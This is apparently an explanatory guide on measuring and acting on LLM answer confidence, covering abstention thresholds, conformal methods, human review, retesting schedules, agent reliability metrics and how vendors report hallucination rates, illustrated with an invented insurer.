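Withholding the bottom group stops 24 errors and loses 16 right answers, or 0.67 for every error. Withholding the middle group as well stops another 21 errors but loses another 39 right answers, or 1.86 for every error. Withholding the middle group is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.86 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A manager who thinks this ratio, c, is 1.5 should keep the middle group, and one who thinks it is 3 should withhold it, so the insurer needs at least a rough estimate of c before choosing a threshold.

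Some buyers find it easier to set minimum standards than to estimate costs. Husain and Saha had six decision models score the chance that each of 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent contained a failure. They wanted at least 80% of flags to be justified and at least 80% of failures to be flagged. Three models, from OpenAI, Perplexity and Liquid, had a threshold that met both standards. Husain and Saha advise choosing the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measuring it on the rest. If no threshold qualifies, the tester should report that instead of relaxing the standard. A model that barely meets the standards on 100 logs might miss them on another 100.

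### Adding the cost of a reviewer

So far, passing a question on has cost and gained nothing. Now suppose that a member of staff takes the withheld questions, always finds the right answer, and costs h units per question. Each review gains 1 − h, so the service should release an answer without review only when

p − c(1 − p) > 1 − h, or p > 1 − h / (1 + c)

With c = 2.5 and h = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.714 to 0.857. Releasing the top group gains 65, and reviewing the other 100 answers gains 50. The total of 115 is higher than the 100 gained by reviewing all 200.

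If reviews became cheaper and h fell to 0.2, the threshold would be 0.943. The group's score of 0.95 is just above that, so the insurer would release its 100 answers even though their real accuracy is only 90%. Releasing them would gain 65, while reviewing them would gain 80. When reviews are cheap, overconfident scores can therefore lead to the wrong choice even in the best group.

Declining can also have a downside, since a customer who gets no answer may ring the call centre or give up. If declining carries a penalty of d and nobody is available to review, the break-even point falls to (c − d)/(1 + c), which is 0.571 when d = 0.5.

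### Conformal prediction

A threshold that worked on 200 marked answers may do worse on the next 200. Conformal prediction methods choose a threshold from marked examples in a way that guarantees an average error rate, and they work with any model and any score. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 studies that apply these methods to language models.

The basic version suits questions with fixed options. Suppose the insurer wants to be right 90% of the time about excesses:

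1. Staff mark 99 past questions with the correct option.
2. For each one, software computes how badly the model did, as one minus the probability it gave to the correct option.
3. Software sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.82.
4. For a new question, the service keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to £400, 0.25 to £250 and 0.05 to "the documents do not settle this", the service keeps both amounts and passes the question on. If the model assigns 0.93 to £400, the service keeps only that amount and answers the customer.

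The guarantee holds because, if the new question resembles the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set of options contains the right one. But the 90% is an average over all the sets. If half the questions produce a single amount, and all the misses (10% of all questions) fall in that half, a fifth of the amounts that customers see are wrong.

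Written answers have no fixed list of options. For these, a variant called conformal risk control counts an error when the service releases a wrong answer, and counts nothing when it abstains. With n marked answers and a target error rate α, it picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Releasing only the insurer's top group meets a 10% target, at 11/201 = 5.5%, but adding the middle group raises the figure to 32/201 = 15.9%, which misses it. The denominator again includes the questions that the service withheld. When only the top group is released, 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, but a customer who receives an answer has a 10% chance of getting a wrong one.

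#### Limiting errors among released answers

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to limit the error rate among the answers customers see. The tester lists K possible thresholds before looking at the results and accepts a small chance δ that the guarantee fails. For each threshold, software computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answers that threshold would release, allowing a failure chance of δ/K. Among the thresholds whose limit is below the target error rate, the method picks the one that releases the most answers. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

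The insurer has three possible thresholds and sets δ at 5%. The top group had 10 errors in 100 marked answers, an observed rate of 10%, which gives an upper limit of about 18%. The insurer can therefore promise an error rate below 20%, but not below 15%. To promise a rate below 10%, it would have needed three or fewer errors in those 100 answers. With 1,000 marked answers and the same observed rate, the upper limit would fall to about 12%.

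Dong and Shinnou report that the method kept error rates within the target on seven language models. Implementations should follow the paper's theorem rather than its printed algorithm, which omits the division by K and tries every observed score as a threshold, making it more likely that a threshold passes by chance.

#### Where the guarantees fail

No method can reach a strict target for free. If a share μ of all answers is wrong, even a score that ranked every error below every right answer would have to withhold at least

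(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, as Kotte (2026) explains in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. For the insurer and a 10% target this is 0.175/0.90 = 19.4%, or 39 of the 200 answers. Its real scores require it to withhold 100. The other 61 are the price of imperfect ranking, and a better score could recover some of them.

Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text. On one set of real search queries, the models were wrong 80% of the time, so limiting errors to 10% of the answers given would have meant withholding at least 78% of answers. At strict targets, the most successful of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Ordinary thresholds, which carry no guarantee, missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. A buyer who can tolerate an occasional miss may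 not need a formal guarantee.

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the marked ones. When Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each marked answer worked well when questions changed gradually but did not help with these abrupt changes. The insurer's new booklets each January are an abrupt change. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out questions but does not claim a guarantee if the questions shift.

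An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of questions. If a fifth of the questions are about travel policies and the rest are about home policies, an overall rate of 10% could consist of 30% on travel and 5% on home. Calibrating each product separately would fix this, but each threshold would be based on fewer marked answers.

The labels used to set a threshold must also be correct. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn a question into a database query. They generated 50 queries per question and used the share that returned the most common result as the confidence score. When they set thresholds for a 10% error rate using the benchmark's usual labels, database experts found error rates of 20.0% and 17.2% on two models. The usual labels count a query as correct if it returns the expected table from one database,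 which a query with a different meaning can do by chance. The experts' rates cover all questions, including those the models declined, so the error rate among released answers was higher. An insurer that sets its threshold with a lenient model judge would also underestimate its error rate.

Ashby and colleagues found that text-only methods kept closer to their targets and produced smaller sets of answers than methods that use token probabilities, the opposite of what they had expected. The studies differ in models and tasks, so the comparison is not controlled, but a customer without access to log-probabilities seems to lose little.

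### What to do with a low score

A low score means only that the answer is doubtful. The best response depends on why.

| Response | Suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Questions the documents can't settle | The assistant declines questions it could have answered |
| Ask the customer | A missing fact, such as which policy | The question is unnecessary, or the answer to it changes nothing |
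| Search for more documents | A missing passage | The search returns an outdated or irrelevant passage |
| Try a stronger model | Difficult wording or arithmetic | The stronger model repeats the error from the same documents |
| Pass to a person | Expensive mistakes | Reviewers are overloaded and approve drafts without checking |

The insurer can sort many cases with simple checks before it spends money. Its software can check whether the customer holds more than one policy and whether the search found any relevant passage. If it found none, another search with different words is worth trying before staff look for a missing document. A decision endpoint could also check whether the reply depends on something the customer has not said, although its answer would need testing like any other.

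Searching again can make an answer worse, because a model that was right without documents may follow an outdated one. Ahmed and colleagues found this with old medical guidance. The second search should therefore exclude expired booklets.

A stronger model's answers must pass the same break-even test as the first model's. The insurer has 100 answers scored below 0.95, of which 55 are right. If a stronger model gets 75 of them right, releasing all its answers gains 75 − 25 × 2.5 = 12.5, compared with 50 for human review at h = 0.5. At the prices in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 4.5 cents, so sending only the doubtful half of questions to such a model adds about 2.3 cents to the average cost per question.

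Retrying after a low score makes it more likely that a wrong answer will get through. Suppose a wrong answer has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the service makes up to three attempts, stopping when one passes, and every answer is wrong, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The insurer therefore has to measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including retries, because the rate it measured on first attempts no longer applies.

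#### Refusals are a different signal

Commercial models can decline requests for safety reasons, and buyers may mistake these refusals for a sign of doubt. When Claude Fable 5.1 declines a request, the API returns a stop reason of "refusal" and a category. Safety classifiers trigger these refusals when they detect requests in restricted categories, not answers that are likely to be wrong. A confident "£250" from the old booklet will not trigger a refusal, but a harmless question with an easy answer may. The customer can set a parameter that sends a refused request to another model, or have its own software retry. The insurer should log refusals separately from low scores and score the second model's answer before releasing it.

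### Human review in practice

Several vendors describe using confidence scores to decide how to handle each result. Snowflake's documentation suggests sending results to an automatic action, a human reviewer or a fallback. Box advises customers who extract data from documents to send any field that scores below a threshold to a review queue, and to give staff a way to correct it. Customers have to build this workflow themselves. Scoring fields separately saves time, because a reviewer can check one doubtful date instead of a whole contract.

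Closer to the insurer's business, Layerup's *Confidence engine* describes an AI agent whose score determines whether a case is resolved automatically, sent to an underwriter or escalated. Its guiding principle is that a score that is too high does more harm than one that is too low, because a low score only triggers a review. This holds as long as reviewers have time for the extra cases. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, the monitoring company Datadog describes scoring the risk of commands written by an AI agent before running them, a use where waiting for a person would defeat the purpose.

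The insurer gets 20,000 questions a month. If it releases only the top group, 10,000 go to staff. At five minutes each, that is 833 hours, or five to six full-time jobs. With three reviewers, who have 450 hours between them, it can do one of two things:

- Check 5,400 questions properly and decline the rest. At a gain of 0.5 per review, this is worth 2,700 units.
- Rush through all 10,000 at 2.7 minutes each. Each review then costs 0.27 instead of 0.5, but if hurried staff are right only 85% of the time, the gain per question is 0.85 − 0.15 × 2.5 − 0.27 = 0.205, or 2,050 units in total.

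Declining nearly half the doubtful questions is better here than pretending to check them all.

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in crowded images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading policy answers is a different task, but a similar effect is plausible. At present 45 of the insurer's 100 doubtful answers are wrong, which keeps reviewers alert, but that share may fall as the assistant improves. The insurer can plant known errors in the queue to keep reviewers alert, and count how many they catch to measure their accuracy.

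### Showing the doubt to customers

A service can release a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Customers then have to review the answer themselves, so the value of this approach depends on how they respond to the warning.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

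Without such cues, people tend to trust answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the wording of the explanations reflected the model's own confidence, people's estimates came closer to its actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

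Visual cues have less evidence behind them. In Do and Ostrand's experiments, people preferred and trusted the version that coloured every phrase by its score, and said it made answers easier to check than plain text did. These are opinions about the display, which people can like without catching more errors.

A warning also leads some customers to ignore right answers. Suppose the insurer releases its 60 middle answers with "I'm not sure, but", and in response customers check and reject half of the 21 wrong answers but also ignore a quarter of the 39 right ones. The gain is 29.25 − 10.5 × 2.5 = 3, compared with a loss of 13.5 without the warning and zero for withholding the answers. If customers rejected only a third of the wrong answers, the loss would be 5.75. The insurer could find out which rejection rate is closer to the truth by showing the warning to a random half of customers and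 checking what they do next.

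## Repeating the measurement as the product changes

The insurer chose its threshold from 200 answers its assistant gave over a few weeks. (All figures for the insurer are invented.) Those results can stop applying if the vendor replaces the model, someone changes the software around it, the facts change, or customers start asking about other things. Most of these changes happen without any decision by the insurer.

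### Why a valid test expires

Some model names always point to the newest version, such as chat-latest on OpenAI's API, which gives developers the latest model available in ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a buyer who tested chat-latest in September had results for a model that the name no longer pointed to after 7 October. OpenAI recommends other models for live services. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots through their consumer interfaces, warns that vendors make many updates without announcing them, so even a model with a fixed name can change.

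The software around the model includes the insurer's instructions and search step, as well as the vendor's code for handling requests. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it changed how its API treats the field that holds a developer's instructions. An insurer that upgraded would be testing a new model and new handling of its instructions at once, so a drop in accuracy could come from either.

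Facts change too, and when they do, the answer key can go out of date as well as the assistant. An assistant that switched to the £400 burst-pipe excess on the right day in January would fail a test whose key still listed £250.

Customers' questions can change even if everything else stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets 80% of ordinary questions right but only 50% of questions about storm damage. If storm questions make up 10% of the total, overall accuracy is 77%. After a bad storm they might make up 40%, and accuracy would fall to 68% even though the assistant was no worse at either kind of question.

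### Faults that the vendor's tests missed

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later it fixed a fault in how both models encoded images, which had made them worse at understanding pictures. The model names stayed the same after the fix. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer that had tested the models on photographs of damaged ceilings on 23 September, for example, would have underrated them. OpenAI did not explain in its changelog how the fault was found.

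Anthropic gave a fuller account of an earlier case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Three separate faults in its serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

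Users noticed the problem first, but their complaints in early August looked normal, and Anthropic began investigating only when they kept coming later in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A customer's test would probably have missed it too. With 0.8% of requests affected, a test of 200 questions would include only one or two affected answers. The insurer should therefore treat complaints as evidence and log the date, question and model name with each one, so that staff can compare clusters of complaints with the dates of known changes.

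### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested how chatbots' answers hold up over time. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. There were 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand against benchmark answers, using five criteria:

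- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be stale.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is worded differently.
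- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers to democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. They also attributed claims to sources inconsistently. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

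Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a chatbot's overall error rate, and repeating them daily doesn't add new subjects, but it can catch errors that occur only on some days. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one day in seven has an 86% chance of answering it correctly in a single day's test, but would give about ten wrong answers if asked daily for ten weeks. The insurer's assistant could make similar errors, such as giving the rule for one policy as if it applied to all of them, or stating last year's excess on some days only.

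Full Fact recorded some of these changes in detail in an earlier trial. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims they were about to debunk, then asked again after their articles appeared. They found 39 major errors in the first five months, but this count is not an error rate because the reporters chose claims that were already causing confusion. Every model that had treated a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real gave a correct answer after publication. Two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth as real. Grok's first answer included a made-up quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Its second answer left out the quotation but said that he was not the mayor.

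Some of the corrected answers cited the new articles, so a chatbot's answer can change when its search tool finds a new page, even if the model hasn't changed. An update to the insurer's document store could have the same effect. A second test should therefore cover questions the assistant answered correctly as well as those it got wrong.

### Testing the product that customers use

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact's trial had used their APIs. OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then the website may have been able to find the published fact checks.

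The objection is partly right, because results from an API do not always carry over to the consumer product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven chatbot systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to the closest matching API models. They used nine benchmarks, asked each question five times both ways, and submitted the two versions within seconds of each other. But the difference usually went against the consumer products:

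| | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average over all systems | 3.4 points higher | |
| Two attempts agree on right or wrong | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking on a test of social bias | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant on the same test | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The last two rows show that the way models are accessed can reverse their ranking. GPT 5.4 Thinking ranked first through the API, but the older model ranked first in the chat interface. Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on a test of common-sense reasoning in the chat interface than through the API.

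They then tried to make the API behave like the chat product. Adding published copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chat product's, but hardly changed the average accuracy gap between the two. Changing the temperature did not significantly change accuracy. The gap could come from some other layer of software, or the vendors may run slightly different models in the API and the chat product, which outsiders can't check.

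Wang and colleagues turned off web search or told the model not to use it, so their results don't show whether Full Fact would have found fewer errors in the consumer products. The difference between API and chat answers may be even larger with search on. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that 70% of Gemini's API answers combined three or more types of source, compared with 19% in its chat interface.

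The insurer's customers reach its assistant through a chat window on its website, so the test questions should go through that window, or at least through the same instructions, search step and filters. If staff use the ChatGPT website for some of their work, the insurer needs to test that separately.

### Why identical requests differ at temperature zero

A retest also has to allow for answers that differ when the product has not changed. Even at a temperature of zero, an answer can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. The batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded.

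Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions with more digits, and their order can depend on the size of the batch.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero. They asked a large open Qwen3 model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer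 depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

Customers of a commercial model can't make that repair, so the insurer should measure the variation instead. It can run its test questions twice on the same day and count how many marks change. At the 96.9% agreement that Wang and colleagues found for APIs, about six marks in 200 would change. The insurer's questions are harder for its assistant than most of those benchmarks were for the models, so it should expect more than six changes.

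### Agents that must succeed every time

Variation matters more for an agent, a system in which a model carries out a task in many steps. To register a claim, the insurer's agent might read the customer's message, find the policy, record the damage and book a plumber. An agent that does this correctly on Monday but sends the plumber to the wrong address on Tuesday has failed, even if its average score is good.

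Researchers therefore count how often an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task, which they write as pass^k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% success rate has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of succeeding on at least one of k attempts, which for this agent is almost 100% when k is eight. A vendor's pass@8 score shows what the agent can do when it has eight tries and someone picks out the good one.

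The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 20. Its average is still 90%, but it succeeds on all eight runs for about 80% of tasks. If it always succeeds on 90 tasks and always fails on ten, it succeeds on all eight runs for 90% of tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. This is more useful to the insurer than an average, because the insurer can give the agent the first group and keep the others for staff.

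To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight is free of failures, so the estimate is 2.2%.

*AgentWorld* takes this to mean that eight users in a row have a 2.2% chance of all having a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support such a precise figure.

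| Successes in ten runs | Estimated pass^8 from the formula | Success rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 17% |
| 7 | 0% | 6% |

One more success raises the estimate from 2.2% to 20%, and a second raises it to 100%. The formula is correct on average, so it works well over many tasks, but for a single task the insurer needs far more than k runs.

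Recent agents still show large gaps between occasional and repeated success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each data-analysis task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% but all three times on only 31%. On a harder group, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task all three times, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11%. However, GPT-6 Astra had no gap on one group, where it solved each task either all three times or never.

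Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for a trend over time. The team at Princeton tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, with 12 measures of reliability. Accuracy had risen noticeably, but reliability had improved only a little, and the leading vendors had similar scores. One of the measures, for consistent outcomes, is the average over tasks of

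(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.64 at 90% and 0 at 50%. It is also 1 if the agent always fails, so a buyer must read it alongside accuracy. Other measures test whether an agent copes with "end my plan" as well as "cancel my subscription", or with a database that returns its columns in a new order.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes such damage the other 1%. For the same reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps its measures separate and advises testers to set the lowest acceptable result for each before the runs begin. The insurer might require that the agent never pay money to the wrong account in 300 runs, however well it does on everything else.

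### A schedule for retesting

A buyer should first ask for a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. A snapshot removes one source of change, but the vendor can still alter its serving software and will eventually retire the model. In August 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down several of its speech-to-text models. The insurer needs to test a replacement and reset its threshold within such a notice period, since a new model may output 0.95 where the old one output 0.75.

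The rest of the schedule could look like this:

| When | What the insurer runs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 20 questions that the assistant has always answered correctly | Sudden faults |
| Every month | A standing set of 200 questions | Gradual or smaller changes |
| Every month | 100 fresh questions from the customer log | New subjects and current accuracy |
| Before a new model, prompt or set of booklets | The standing set on the old and new versions, on the same day | Whether the change does harm |

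At the hypothetical price of $0.009 per answer, the daily run of 20 questions costs 18 cents, and running the standing set each month costs $1.80. If one of the daily answers is wrong, the software can ask that question five more times before alerting anyone. A fault that made 0.8% of answers wrong would have about a 68% chance of appearing at least once in a week of daily runs.

The standing set shows whether something has changed, because the questions stay the same. But if staff keep adjusting the assistant's instructions to pass the test, they will slowly fit the assistant to those 200 questions, and the set will not include subjects that customers have only begun to ask about. Adding fresh questions helps with both problems. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an extreme version, a test of six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 that used 150 new multiple-choice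 questions each day, drawn from that day's news on six regional BBC services. The best systems got about 94% to 96% right, on facts too recent to have been in their training data. The insurer can write a few questions from each new booklet on the day it takes effect. Its 100 fresh questions give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it should pool three months of them before drawing firm conclusions about a trend.

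#### When a change is larger than chance

Suppose the assistant got 145 of the 200 standing questions right in October and 135 in November. If these were two separate samples, a drop of five points would be well within the error margin of nine. But they are the same questions, so the insurer can ignore those whose marks didn't change and count only those that did. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the assistant is no better or worse than before, a change in either direction is equally likely. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce if

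|b − c| > 2 × √(b + c)

If 15 answers got worse and 5 got better, the difference is 10 and the limit is 8.9, so the insurer should investigate. If 25 got worse and 15 got better, the difference is still 10, but the limit rises to 12.6, so random variation could easily explain the drop.

This rule gives a false alarm about once in 20 tests. An insurer that ran it every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Replacing the 2 with a 3 cuts that to about 13%, but the test then misses more real changes. For a monthly test, it seems better to keep the 2 and confirm any alarm by running both versions again. If the old version is no longer available, the insurer can only compare new answers with the stored ones. An unusually lucky run in October would then make November look worse every time the insurer repeated the comparison.

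Asking each standing question five times reduces this problem and raises the cost from $1.80 to $9. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each change as well as its direction. A drop from five right answers to three on a question then counts as a partial decline, while a single run might have shown no change.

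## How vendors report error rates

Buyers usually see a vendor's error rate long before they have graded any answers themselves. Headlines often leave out the rate's denominator, and two vendors that both publish a "hallucination rate" may use different denominators.

### One test, three error rates

Suppose two models each face the same 1,000 questions. (Both models are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
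|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 650 |
| Wrong | 100 | 250 |
| Declined | 300 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 71.4% |

B has the higher accuracy, but A does better on every error rate. The insurer can use the error rate over all questions to estimate how many wrong answers to expect. With 20,000 questions a month (also invented), A would give 2,000 wrong answers and B 5,000. The error rate over attempted questions is the risk that an answer a customer has just received is wrong. The last rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't give the right answer. A usually declines, while B usually guesses.

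That last rate can rise even when the model improves. If A correctly answers 200 of the 300 questions it previously declined, it has 800 right, 100 wrong and 100 declined. It makes as many errors as before, but the rate doubles from 25% to 50% because the denominator, the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, falls from 400 to 200.

### What the 4.2% is a percentage of

In November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's model had a 4.2% hallucination rate on factual questions. The figure comes from AA-Omniscience v1.1, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The article does not give the denominator.

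Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Models answer without search or other tools. GPT-5.6 Luna then marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

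hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly. Voss adds that this was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Carbon therefore got at least 1,350 of the 3,000 questions right, leaving at most 1,650. Since 4.2% of 1,650 is 69, Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 69 questions, or 2.3% of the total. Google could truthfully advertise the same result as "about 2%".

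The article also leaves out how much reasoning the model did. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 11% for Carbon with high reasoning, second to the 4% of an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark's results page lists 4% for Carbon with medium reasoning, so the 4.2% almost certainly belongs to that setting. Readers who didn't know this would have struggled to reconcile the press coverage of the launch. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reported a higher rate for Carbon than for Argon, while the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate.

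Grading mistakes also matter when so few answers are marked wrong. If GPT-5.6 Luna marked 1% of Carbon's correct answers as wrong, that would account for about 14 of the 69 answers marked wrong.

A model with little knowledge can also get a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 8%. On the older version, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

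Given the accuracy, a reader can convert the hallucination rate into the other two rates. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate times (1 − accuracy). Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score are enough to calculate the third. The table includes figures calculated this way where the company's pages omit them.

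| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Published or implied hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the benchmark, 67, but a hallucination rate of about 57% (calculated from rounded figures). That rate looks high because it is a share of only the 21% of questions that Fable failed to answer correctly. Fable gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions. A buyer who compared its 57% with Carbon's 4.2% at medium reasoning would conclude that Fable makes about 14 times as many errors, but the ratio across all questions is closer to five.

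Journalists also get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate as a share of total answers, but its figures of 54% for accuracy and 88% for hallucination would then add up to 142%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Voss may have made a similar mistake when writing that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions in a Stanford report. The report's data came from AA-Omniscience, so the 22% is probably a share of the questions that Grok did not get right.

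These figures are of little use for judging the insurer's assistant, which works from documents. A leaderboard run by the company Vectara is closer to that use, because it tests whether summaries are faithful to a supplied text. Voss quotes rates from July 2026, with 7% of summaries unfaithful for GPT 5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A faithful summary of the insurer's outdated 2025 booklet would still pass this test.

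### What system cards report

A system card (Google calls it a model card) is a document that a vendor publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model. Three cards from the second half of 2025 show how differently vendors can report factual errors.

| Card | Factual errors | Declined answers | Calibration of factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Share of claims with an error, share of responses with a major error, share of test questions answered wrongly | Readers can work them out for the test questions only | No figures |
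| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Right and wrong answers to questions asked without tools | Separate count | No figures |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | One score per benchmark | Not separated from wrong answers | No figures |

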